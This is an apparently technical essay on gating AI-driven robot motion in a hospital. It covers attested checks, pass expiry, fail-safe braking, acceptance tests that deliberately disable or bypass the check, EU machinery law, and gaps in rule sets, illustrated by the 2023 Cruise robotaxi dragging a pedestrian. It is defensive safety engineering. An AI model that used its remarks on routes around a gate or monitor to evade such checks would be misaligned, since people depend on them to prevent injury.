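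Qin and colleagues tested the design in simulation, using an arm on a mobile base. In 1,000 trials, it blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and allowed all 493 authorised ones. They report an average interception rate of 96.2% over five runs, compared with 59.5% for a simpler set of fixed rules that did not detect forbidden zones or missing human approvals. In a separate experiment, removing the admission step reduced interception from 97.2% to 50.9%.

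They also prove that no request can reach the motors without passing both steps. The 17 failures are consistent with the proof, because those requests went through both steps but received the wrong answer. However, the proof assumes that the motors have only one source of commands, which is the hardest part to establish on a physical robot. Qin and colleagues support this assumption with an audit of 240,000 decision logs from the checking software. A command that took another route would not appear in those logs, so an engineer also has to measure at the motors.

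The results for monitoring after release are much less informative because they mostly reflect the simulation's settings. The monitor detected 61.3% of rule violations, but only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close. Detection is random in the simulation, with probabilities that average 60%, and the monitor ignores nearby people in three of the four simulated environments. We therefore cannot use these figures to predict how well a real monitor would detect a patient.

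Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not suit models that turn images directly into continuous movement, because these models do not request named skills. They suggest applying the rules to the movement itself in such cases, for example by limiting the speed of the hand. The hospital robot would need both admission for each step of an errand and a gate for each chunk.

### What can change while the robot waits

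Even a gate that cannot be bypassed can allow a dangerous motion if the ward has changed since the check. Suppose scoring the hospital robot's chunk takes 183.9 milliseconds, as with Pre-VLA. Suppose also that producing an attestation takes 97.8 milliseconds and verifying it takes 5.1, as in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests. The total delay would be 286.8 milliseconds, which is plausible although the times come from different machines.

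*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.6 m/s as an example of the top human speed that a safety calculation might assume. At that speed, a person covers 0.46 m during the delay. If the check found the person exactly 0.5 m away, only 4 cm could remain when the motors start. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.0 m/s from the standard ISO 13855. At that speed, the person would cover 0.57 m and could already have reached the robot.

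The chunk then takes another 0.8 seconds. By the time it ends, the sensor data behind the pass are almost 1.1 seconds old, long enough for someone to walk 1.74 m at 1.6 m/s. Speeding up the attestation would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

An expiry time limits how old a pass can be when the motors start. Engineers can calculate it from the extra distance the check allows for people's movement. If the check requires 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m, the extra 0.2 m covers 125 milliseconds of walking at 1.6 m/s, so the gate should refuse any pass based on data older than 125 milliseconds. A process that takes 286.8 milliseconds would fail every time, and the engineers would have to make it faster or require 0.96 m.

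The gate can time the check itself, starting a timer when it issues the one-time number and stopping it when the record arrives, so it doesn't have to rely on the robot's clock. If the check program reads the sensors only after receiving the number, the data cannot be older than the time on the gate's timer. The gate accepts each number only once, and after a restart it should cancel all outstanding numbers so that a record from before the restart cannot release a motion.

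The robot can also avoid waiting for a new attestation before every chunk. At start-up, the protected check program can create a signing key, and the hardware can attest the program and the key together. The program then signs each record with that key, which takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The gate still receives evidence for every chunk, provided the key never leaves the protected region.

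Each new chunk also needs to pass its own check, which should start from the robot's actual position and speed to catch any jump between chunks.

### Releasing a motion only with a way to stop

A check that covers a whole chunk has to allow for everything a person might do before the chunk ends. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), which describes simulated tasks for robots working with people, notes that checking only once before execution greatly restricts what a robot can do. Fail-safe planning, which Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have developed for robot arms, avoids this by approving a much shorter movement together with a way to stop.

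Thumm and Althoff's group call their system SARA shield. It begins with the robot at rest, which it treats as safe, and repeats the same procedure at every time step:

1. It plans one time step of the intended movement, followed by braking to a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy until it has stopped, and all the space that each part of a person's body could reach in that time.
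3. If the two never overlap, the robot carries out the time step and stores the braking plan.
4. If they could overlap, the robot carries out the last braking plan that passed.

The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop. If a pass is late or missing, it can carry out the stop it has already checked, without making a new decision. In an earlier version of the shield, described in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), the braking plan follows the same path as the intended movement, so it cannot take the arm somewhere unexpected.

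A simplified calculation for the hospital robot's base shows how much space this saves. Let v be the base's speed, a its braking rate, w the person's walking speed, s the age of the sensor data when the movement starts, and T the length of the movement that the gate releases. If the robot drives straight towards someone who is walking towards it, the distance at the time of the measurement must be at least

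d = 0.5 + vT + v²/(2a) + w(s + T + v/a).

The terms after 0.5 are the distance the robot travels before braking, its braking distance, and the distance the person walks until the robot has stopped. With braking at 2 m/s² and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the required distances are:

| Base speed | Whole chunk (T = 0.8 s, s = 0.287 s) | One action (T = 0.05 s, s = 0.1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 4.09 m | 1.84 m |
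| 0.5 m/s | 3.10 m | 1.23 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 2.57 m | 0.92 m |

A robot that needs four metres of clear floor ahead would spend most of its time waiting. With a release for each action, it could drive at full speed down an empty corridor and slow down as people came closer. The motion check would have to be fast, but a slower learned verifier could still score each chunk of actions in advance.

Even so, the robot could not put a cup beside someone if it had to assume the person might lunge at it at 1.6 m/s. *Human-Robot Gym* describes the same difficulty with handovers, and adds a mode that slows the robot to 5 mm/s before any contact. Thumm and colleagues' 2024 version instead permits contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below the pain and injury limits for the body part it would touch. It distinguishes a hand that can move away from one the robot could trap against a table, because experiments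 suggest that safe forces can be up to 20 times higher when the person can move. On the ward, either approach would break the 0.5 m rule, so the hospital would have to approve a separate rule for deliveries.

The braking also has to suit what the robot is carrying. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the tea by about 11 degrees, which could spill a full cup without a lid. A gentler stop requires more space in front of the robot.

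For SARA shield's guarantee, Thumm and colleagues assume that the error and delay in measuring a person's position stay within known limits. Their experiments used a motion-tracking system with markers, which patients do not wear. The 2026 version uses two cameras instead. It predicts a person's movements and draws a sphere around each predicted joint position, using conformal prediction to choose the size. These regions have 7.6 times less volume than those based on a fixed top speed, so the robot stops less often for movements that people are unlikely to make.

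When this version receives an unfamiliar image or pose, it continues with its previous prediction instead of stopping, which reduced interruptions by 24%. The stored prediction gets one step shorter with each reuse, so old data cannot keep the robot moving indefinitely.

The researchers put the rate of dangerous failures at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just below the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, a reliability grade in ISO 13849-1 that collaborative robots commonly need. They describe the result as necessary but not sufficient for that grade. It applies to a test in which the person spent only 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace. If a ward robot spent 23 minutes an hour near people and failures increased in proportion, the upper bound would be almost ten times the limit. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present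 throughout, which would stop being true within minutes on a hospital ward. The researchers leave handling arrivals and departures to future work.

### Robots that fall without power

The hospital robot's wheeled base stays upright without motor power, and brakes hold its arm, so withholding power until the check passes is a reasonable default once the robot has stopped. But a robot on two legs or two wheels has to keep moving its motors to stay upright. If such a robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m when it loses power, it releases about 470 joules, roughly as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from ten metres. Cutting the power because a record arrived 20 milliseconds late could make the robot fall and injure someone the gate is meant to protect.

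The gate on a balancing robot should therefore block new task movements while leaving the balance controller powered. The robot can stand still or take a recovery step, then sit or kneel under control before the power goes off. In fail-safe planning, the braking plan would have to end in a posture the robot can hold without power, not just at zero speed. The check would also have to cover the space the robot needs to reach that posture.

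This makes the balance controller an exception to the rule that nothing moves without a pass. An engineer has to limit what the controller can do, because otherwise the model could move the robot across the room by repeatedly making it lose its balance. The controller also becomes part of the safety equipment and has to be tested as such.

EU law allows such a design in some cases. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors after a stop. If operation requires the motors to stay powered during a stop, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

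There is no finished international standard for these robots yet. According to the proposal for one submitted to ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft on 21 June 2025, according to the listing *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025) from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. A parallel European project started on 2 March 2026, according to DIN. By mid-2026, ISO had begun consulting its members on a committee draft, so the requirements could still change considerably.

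ISO's draft covers industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they use legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that prohibit or restrict public access, so a balancing robot on a hospital ward would be outside its scope. For non-industrial settings, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft leaves integrating these robots into a particular workplace to a second part.

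### An acceptance test

To test the gate, the hospital has to make the check fail on purpose. In the following tests, everything except the fault should be correct, so that a refusal can have only one cause.

| Fault | What the tester does | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings | Loads last year's file, with an arm limit of 200 mm/s instead of 250 | The fingerprint does not match the approved file, and the motors stay off |
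| Altered rule set | Deletes the fasting rule but leaves the version number at 14 | The gate rejects the record because the rule set's fingerprint has changed |
| Reused record | Sends an earlier harmless chunk again with its genuine record | The gate rejects the one-time number because it has already accepted it |
| Late record | Holds back a valid record until 10 ms after its expiry time | The gate rejects the record, and the robot stays still or completes its verified stop |
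| Check disabled | Shuts down the check program while the model continues to propose chunks | No record arrives, and the gate releases nothing |
| Verifier unreachable | Disconnects the device that verifies the records during a drive | The permission to move expires, and the robot completes its verified stop |

The tester should measure the motor current and the movement of the joints and wheels instead of relying on the gate's log. Each test should cover both the arm and the base, once starting from rest and once during a movement. The tester should also check the recorded reason for each rejection. If the gate rejects a late record because the tester damaged its signature by mistake, the test has not shown that the expiry time works.

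Reconnecting the verifier needs a separate test. The model may have proposed dozens of chunks during the interruption. If these are queued, the gate must discard them and request a new check. Otherwise, the robot could start moving on a plan based on where people were a minute ago.

A gate that never opened would pass every test in the table, so the tester should mix in valid records at random and count how many the gate refuses. Staff who see the robot stop for no reason several times a day will look for a way to bypass the gate.

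### How many trials are enough

Some of these faults produce the same result every time, so a single trial will reveal, for example, that the software never compares the rule set's fingerprint. Others depend on timing. A late record might get through only if it arrives while the gate is busy with another message, so the tester has to repeat the trial many times with different delays.

Suppose the gate refuses all 100 faulty records in a test. If the trials are independent, a gate that accepts 3% of such records would get the same result about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the test just rules out a 3% rate at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a 2% rate, because a gate with that rate would pass about 13% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to SafeGate's zero failures on 100 unsafe commands.

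More generally, after n trials without a false acceptance, the highest rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a false acceptance. If one occurs, the total rises to about 4,740, and somebody should find and correct the cause before starting again. At ten seconds each, 3,000 trials take a little over eight hours, so a test bench could test for one kind of fault overnight. Testing all six kinds to the same limit would take 18,000 trials, or about 50 hours.

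A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If 5% of the hospital robot's 4,500 chunks an hour should be refused, a gate that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of those would release a bad chunk about every four and a half hours. Not every bad chunk would hurt someone, but a hospital would probably not accept that rate if the gate were its only protection.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the faults that will occur in use. Replaying one record 3,000 times gives good evidence about that record but little about others. The tester should vary the chunk, the delay, the network load and the robot's speed, and someone other than the gate's developers should choose some of the cases.

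Trials alone cannot establish the failure rates that safety standards require. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers would have to run it for about three million hours (roughly 340 years) without a dangerous failure. They therefore combine tests with analysis of the design, for example checking whether a second channel can still stop the robot after the first one fails.

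### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives the hospital some support for such tests. Manufacturers must design machines so that users can test the safety functions where applicable, supply any special equipment needed and, where appropriate, describe the test procedures. If the manufacturer relies on the gate to reduce a risk, the hospital could reasonably ask for a way to send the gate a late or reused record.

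Several of the Regulation's other requirements match rows in the acceptance test. A machine must not start unexpectedly, and a lost wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. A machine must not drop what it is holding, so the hospital robot's gripper should keep hold of the cup when the power goes off.

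A machine must identify its safety software and collect evidence of changes to it. The log of software versions must remain available for five years, and self-evolving machines must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Where relevant, a machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in hardware that gives access to safety-critical software.

The evidence has to cover legitimate changes as well as illegitimate ones. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a guide for Spanish manufacturers, makes the same point about authorised interventions. So when the technician restores last year's settings, the robot should record the change even though the technician was allowed to make it. A tester can check this during the wrong-settings trial.

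If the manufacturer uploads new safety software on 1 March 2027, the log of that version must remain available until 1 March 2032. If the robot counts as self-evolving, the data on a decision it makes that day must be kept until 1 March 2028. If an injury claim arrives in the second year, the software version might still be on file but the data on the decision might not. The hospital may therefore want to agree with the manufacturer to keep the decision data longer.

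The Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive when it starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Interempresas describes the record-keeping duties as applying to machines that enter the market from that date, so they do not automatically apply to a robot already working on a ward. But anyone who later changes that robot in a way its manufacturer did not foresee must carry out a new conformity assessment if the change creates a hazard that needs significant new protection. Replacing the robot's model with a more capable one could be such a change.

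The Machinery Regulation does not yet have harmonised standards for AI, which would give manufacturers a presumption of compliance. EUROGIP reports that, until these exist, manufacturers may rely on the corresponding standards or common specifications under the EU's AI Act. The Regulation's safety requirements still apply in full. They do not set a maximum false-acceptance rate for a gate or a number of trials, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to agree on both.

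## What a passed check misses when the rules are incomplete

Even if the hospital robot's gate passes every acceptance test, so that no chunk reaches the motors without passing the check, the robot can still hurt a patient with a movement that no rule forbids.

### Two sources of harm after a pass

A check can catch a harmful movement only if the movement breaks a written rule. It may miss even some of these, perhaps because a sensor reading was wrong or a visitor walked in after the check. Harmful movements that break no rule will pass even a perfect check. Faster checks, attestation and mathematical proofs can therefore reduce only the harm from movements that break a rule, and Gabbay attaches the same caveat to cryptographic certificates.

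Suppose a robot's model proposes 100 movements that would hurt someone, and the rules forbid 80 of them. A check that misses 5% of forbidden movements lets through an average of 4 of the 80, plus the 20 that no rule covers, for a total of 24. A perfect check still lets through 20. If engineers keep the imperfect check but extend the rules to cover 90 of the 100, it lets through an average of 4.5 of the 90, plus the 10 that no rule covers, for a total of 14.5.

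In general, the number of harmful movements that get through is

H × (1 − c + cm),

where H is the number of harmful movements proposed, c is the share that the rules cover, and m is the share of covered movements that the check misses. For the 100 harmful movements, this gives:

| | Rules cover 80 | Rules cover 85 | Rules cover 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check misses 5% | 24 | 19.25 | 14.5 |
| Check misses none | 20 | 15 | 10 |

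Covering five more cases therefore does slightly more good than making the check perfect. Coverage is also harder to measure. Engineers can estimate m by giving the check movements that break the rules and counting how many it passes, but to estimate c that way they would need examples of hazards that nobody has thought of.

The scalding tea breaks none of the robot's four limits, so it is one of the 20 uncovered cases. If the hospital adds a rule against carrying liquids above 60 °C, the tea becomes a covered case, but the robot must then measure the liquid's temperature. If a lid hides the liquid from the robot's thermal camera in 5% of hot drinks, the check will miss those drinks.

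### Kinds of gap

A rule set can be incomplete in several ways, and each needs a different repair:

| Gap | Example on the ward | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | No rule mentions hot liquids | Add a rule |
| Missing fact about the scene | A rule forbids hot drinks, but the robot has no information about the temperature | Add a sensor, or ask a nurse |
| Wrong threshold | The rule permits drinks up to 70 °C, which can still scald | Lower the limit |
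| False assumption | The braking distance assumes a dry floor, and somebody has just mopped it | Measure the braking and adjust the distance |
| Harm after the task | The robot leaves hot tea in an empty day room, and a confused patient finds it later | Add a rule about how the robot may leave the room |

A wrong threshold or a false assumption in a rule can be harder to notice than a missing rule, because staff may think the existing rule covers the hazard. If the limit is 70 °C, a drink at 68 °C breaks no rule but can still scald, so it belongs with the uncovered cases.

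When a fact is missing, the result depends on how the software handles an unknown value. If the "hot" field defaults to "no", every cup passes until somebody changes the field. It is safer to fail the check until somebody supplies the value. Systems that cannot ask for missing information tend to go ahead. Obi and colleagues found that, of the 21 commands on which SafeGate deferred, SELP authorised 16 and RoboGuard 15.

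A definition of safety can leave out harm that occurs after the task. The definition that Obi and colleagues use covers only the states up to sₙ, in which the robot finishes. The day room is empty at sₙ, so nobody is exposed to the hot tea until the patient walks in later.

### The same movement under different definitions of safety

Even a simple rule like "do not collide with anything" requires deciding which collisions count. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a wheeled robot's controller is safe under four different definitions of safety. They described the robot's decisions and physical motion in one mathematical model and carried out the proofs with theorem-proving software.

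Static safety requires that the robot never touch an obstacle, provided the obstacles stay still. Passive safety allows for obstacles that move at up to a known top speed, but requires only that the robot be stationary when a collision happens. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. Passive orientation safety limits the robot's responsibility to what it can see, so a collision with someone who approaches from behind need not count as a violation.

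For the first three definitions, the proofs give the distance that the robot must keep. If the robot drives straight at a constant speed s, the distances are:

- static: s²/(2b) + εs
- passive: the static distance + V(ε + s/b)
- passive friendly: the passive distance + V²/(2bₒ) + τV

Here b is the robot's braking rate and ε is the longest time it needs to react. V is the obstacle's top speed, bₒ is its braking rate and τ is its reaction time.

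Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1.0 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. A porter is pushing a bed towards it at 1.6 m/s, needs a second to react and can slow the bed at 1 m/s². The definitions then give different verdicts:

| Definition | Required distance | Bed 1 m away | Bed 2 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.35 m | pass | pass |
| Passive | 1.31 m | fail | pass |
| Passive friendly | 4.19 m | fail | fail |

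The static passes don't show that the robot is safe here, because the bed is moving. The passive verdict at 2 m is correct, but it may not be what the hospital wants. The robot stops after 0.6 seconds with the bed still 0.69 m away. If the porter comes round a corner and sees the robot only then, the bed will hit the robot and knock over the tea, because it needs another 2.88 m to stop.

This still counts as safe under passive safety, which requires the robot's distance to every obstacle to be greater than zero only while the robot is moving. A stationary robot always meets that condition. Mitsch and colleagues point out that passive safety lets a robot stop in unsafe places, and they prove the friendly version to address this.

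Their proofs also exposed a gap in an existing rule. A well-known method from 1997 permits any speed from which the robot can brake before it reaches the nearest obstacle, but it ignores the robot's reaction time. In the example above, that method would require 0.25 m instead of 0.35 m. Trying to prove a rule can therefore reveal that it is too weak, but not that the definition of safety leaves out a hazard. For example, none of these formulas covers what the robot is carrying.

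The proofs for static and passive safety also assume that the robot starts clear of every obstacle. They do not apply to a vehicle that starts with a person underneath it, as a robotaxi did in San Francisco in 2023.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi was crossing an intersection next to a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

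These details come from a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car moved off because its software selected the wrong response to the collision.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. According to Exponent, the software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a person for this purpose, so its failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the choice.

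Two errors led the car to move after the impact. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore recorded a side impact and made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the software rejected that position because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map.

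These were errors in perception and the map, and the rules already covered the situation. If the software had recognised a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. In the earlier count, this accident would be one of the four covered cases that the check missed.

The rules were also incomplete. The software assumed that the car had hit a person, but its rules still let the car drive off after a side impact without establishing where that person was. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that before a vehicle moves, the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. The robotaxi had begun tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, then lost track of her in the last two seconds. If the rules had required the car to stay stopped after losing track of a person, it would not have driven off, even with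 the wrong impact location and the wrong map.

Exponent's analysis points to another missing rule. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but did not consider that they might hit each other and that one might then land in front of the robotaxi.

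It is less clear whether a rule for this case would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Koopman, working from the same analysis, writes that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. Large parts of the published analysis are redacted, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement.

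An attested record of the robotaxi's decision would have shown approved software applying the approved response to a side impact. The record would have been valid even though the impact location was wrong and a rule was missing, so requiring it before the car moved would not have protected the woman.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation in January 2025. By then Cruise had ceased operations, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

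### Looking for missing rules before an accident

One systematic way to look for missing rules is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each command could contribute to a loss. For the command "let go of the cup", they would ask what happens if the robot:

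- does not let go when it should (the patient pulls at the cup and spills the tea);
- lets go when it should not (the patient is asleep);
- lets go too early or too late (the patient's fingers have not closed yet);
- stops opening its gripper too soon (a finger catches the handle).

Each answer suggests a rule. Asking the second question about the command "drive off after a collision" readily raises the possibility that a person is under the car. But the method depends on people taking the answers seriously. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. He recommends not letting developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering.

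STPA can also miss whatever the analysts leave out of the diagram. If the diagram ends at the robot's gripper and omits the kitchen, the analysts may not ask how hot the tea is. Feng and colleagues note in their survey that work in this tradition has focused on hardware and the software that connects it, so engineers have less experience applying STPA to models that decide what a robot should do.

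ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Koopman cites it because Exponent found no failed component in the robotaxi. Under the standard, engineers separate known hazardous situations from unknown ones and try to shrink the unknown group through analysis and testing.

Testing alone can take a very long time to find a rare hazard. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with its original software every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one in a given distance is

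1 − e^(−distance driven / average distance between collisions).

Over five million miles, the fleet would have had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the problem at least once. For a 95% chance, it would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles.

A hospital can roughly estimate how many hazards its analysis has missed by having two teams list hazards separately. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 30 are 60% of the total, so there are about 50 in total. The two teams have found 46 different hazards, so about four remain. This is probably an underestimate, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Including a nurse or a patient on one team should help.

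### Testing the rules themselves

Software can test a rule set for contradictions and for rules that have no effect. A solver such as Z3, which SafeGate uses, could answer three questions about the ward's rules:

1. Is there a delivery that satisfies all of them?
2. For each rule, is there a situation that breaks it?
3. Is there a situation that breaks only that rule?

If the answer to the first question is no, the rules contradict each other. For example, a requirement to put the cup in the patient's hand contradicts the 0.5 m rule. If nothing can break a rule, the rule is empty. The rule "if the drink is hot, fit a lid" is empty when no part of the software marks drinks as hot. If the answer is no only to the third question, the rule may be redundant, which is harmless but worth checking in case somebody mistyped a limit.

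These tests take little effort, and the hospital could repeat them whenever somebody edits a rule. But they check only the rules that exist. The robot's four original limits would pass all three tests, because they don't contradict each other and a movement can break each one separately, yet none of them covers hot liquids.

### Protection against hazards that nobody listed

Some safeguards, such as monitoring the assumptions behind a proof, can work without a rule for the particular hazard. Mitsch and colleagues derived conditions that a robot can check while driving to confirm that its controller's decisions are ones the proof allows. They also note that a proof cannot show whether its model of the world is realistic, so monitoring is needed to connect the model to the world.

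The hospital robot's monitor could measure braking deceleration. If a wet floor reduces it from 2 to 1.2 m/s², the passive safety distance at full speed rises from 1.31 m to 2.01 m. The robot could slow down as soon as the monitor detected the change. If the monitor detected it only while the robot was braking for someone 1.5 m away, it would be too late to keep the guarantee.

The Cruise accident shows how useful a general monitor can be. About four seconds after the robotaxi began to drag the woman, its software detected that one rear wheel was not turning in step with the others and stopped the car. The monitor was designed to detect when the car was not moving as expected, not to detect a person under it. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to the investigation report by Cruise's law firm. But the monitor could react only after she had been injured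 further.

Deferring can prevent such harm if the robot stays still while it waits. SafeGate can defer on an unmatched hazard only if its language model recognises the hazard. A broader rule would be to stop after any unexpected contact and stay still until a person has looked at the scene. Cruise's remote staff connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for them would have been justified even if the car blocked traffic.

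Waiting can also cause harm. A robot that stops in front of a lift may delay an emergency response, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. If the hospital robot's arm has trapped a patient's hand, staying in position could make the injury worse. The hospital needs a separate rule for releasing the pressure without starting a new movement that could cause harm.

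Another approach tries to limit side effects without listing them all. The planner compares the room before and after a proposed task and penalizes changes the task didn't require, especially those that are hard to undo. If putting the cup in front of the patient's call button would stop the patient from reaching it, the penalty would favor another place on the table. This doesn't require a rule about call buttons, but the planner's model of the room must include what the patient can reach.

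This approach would do little to stop the robot from delivering scalding tea. Putting a drink beside the patient is the change the nurse requested, and a model of the room that omits temperature would represent a scalding drink and a cold one identically. Penalising every change heavily enough to prevent that delivery might stop the robot from delivering anything.

### Learning rules from incidents

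An accident can reveal a missing rule, but the rule engineers add depends on how they describe what happened. Cruise's recall report describes a problem that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the vehicle's path. A rule for only that case would not protect someone whose coat is caught in a door. Koopman's rule, which requires knowing where everyone is, would cover both cases but would also stop the car more often.

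The description of the incident also has to be complete. Koopman notes that neither Cruise's first report to NHTSA, due within a day, nor its ten-day report mentioned that the car had dragged the woman. A person or an automatic system writing a new rule from those reports might have tried to improve the car's braking and left its decision to drive off unchanged.

Near misses provide more data than injuries do. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one, and three of those caused injuries. Near misses may show where a robot often comes too close to people, but they are less likely to reveal a hazard that begins only after contact.

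Hospitals could learn faster by sharing incident reports. If a hazard appears once in 100,000 deliveries, a hospital that makes 100 a day would encounter it about every three years. A hundred such hospitals together would encounter it about every ten days. Each hospital would benefit only if the others reported near misses promptly and the manufacturer tested each new rule before sending it to every robot.

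### Whether an incomplete check is worth having

In the example at the start of this section, 1% of the proposed movements were harmful. If the check with 80% coverage rejects no safe movements, only about 0.24% of the movements it passes are harmful. This is a large improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to think of every hazard. A speed limit can protect a patient from a fast-moving arm even if no rule covers hot drinks.

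A reliable check also helps engineers learn from accidents. If an investigator can confirm that the intended rules were in force, that the check used accurate data and that the motors moved only as the check allowed, the remaining explanation is a gap in the rules. Without that evidence, the hospital might spend months looking for a software fault when it should add a rule about temperature.

The main danger is that people will rely on a pass and remove other protection. Suppose a nurse who watches the robot would stop half of the harmful movements of every kind. The nurse alone would let 50 of the 100 through, the check alone would let 24 through, and the two together would let 12 through. Replacing the nurse with the check would be an improvement, though keeping both would be better. But if the rules covered only 40 of the 100, the check alone would let 62 through, and removing the nurse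 would make the ward more dangerous. The check alone is safer than the nurse alone only if the rules cover at least about 53 of the 100, and the hospital does not know how many they cover.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early. A driver could have stopped the car from dragging the woman, and might have slowed it before the first impact. Likewise, a nurse is more likely to notice steam rising from a cup than the robot is by checking its four limits.

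Reassuring names can add to the problem. The robotaxi was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the term means only that the vehicle is stable and stopped, and does not guarantee minimal risk. A green light labelled "safe" on the hospital robot could mislead staff in the same way.

The display could instead show "speed, distance and area checked" and list the drink's temperature as unchecked. A nurse would then know to feel the cup before handing it to the patient. The display still could not list a hazard that nobody had thought of, so the hospital should keep someone nearby during deliveries until it has good evidence that the robot can deliver safely on its own.
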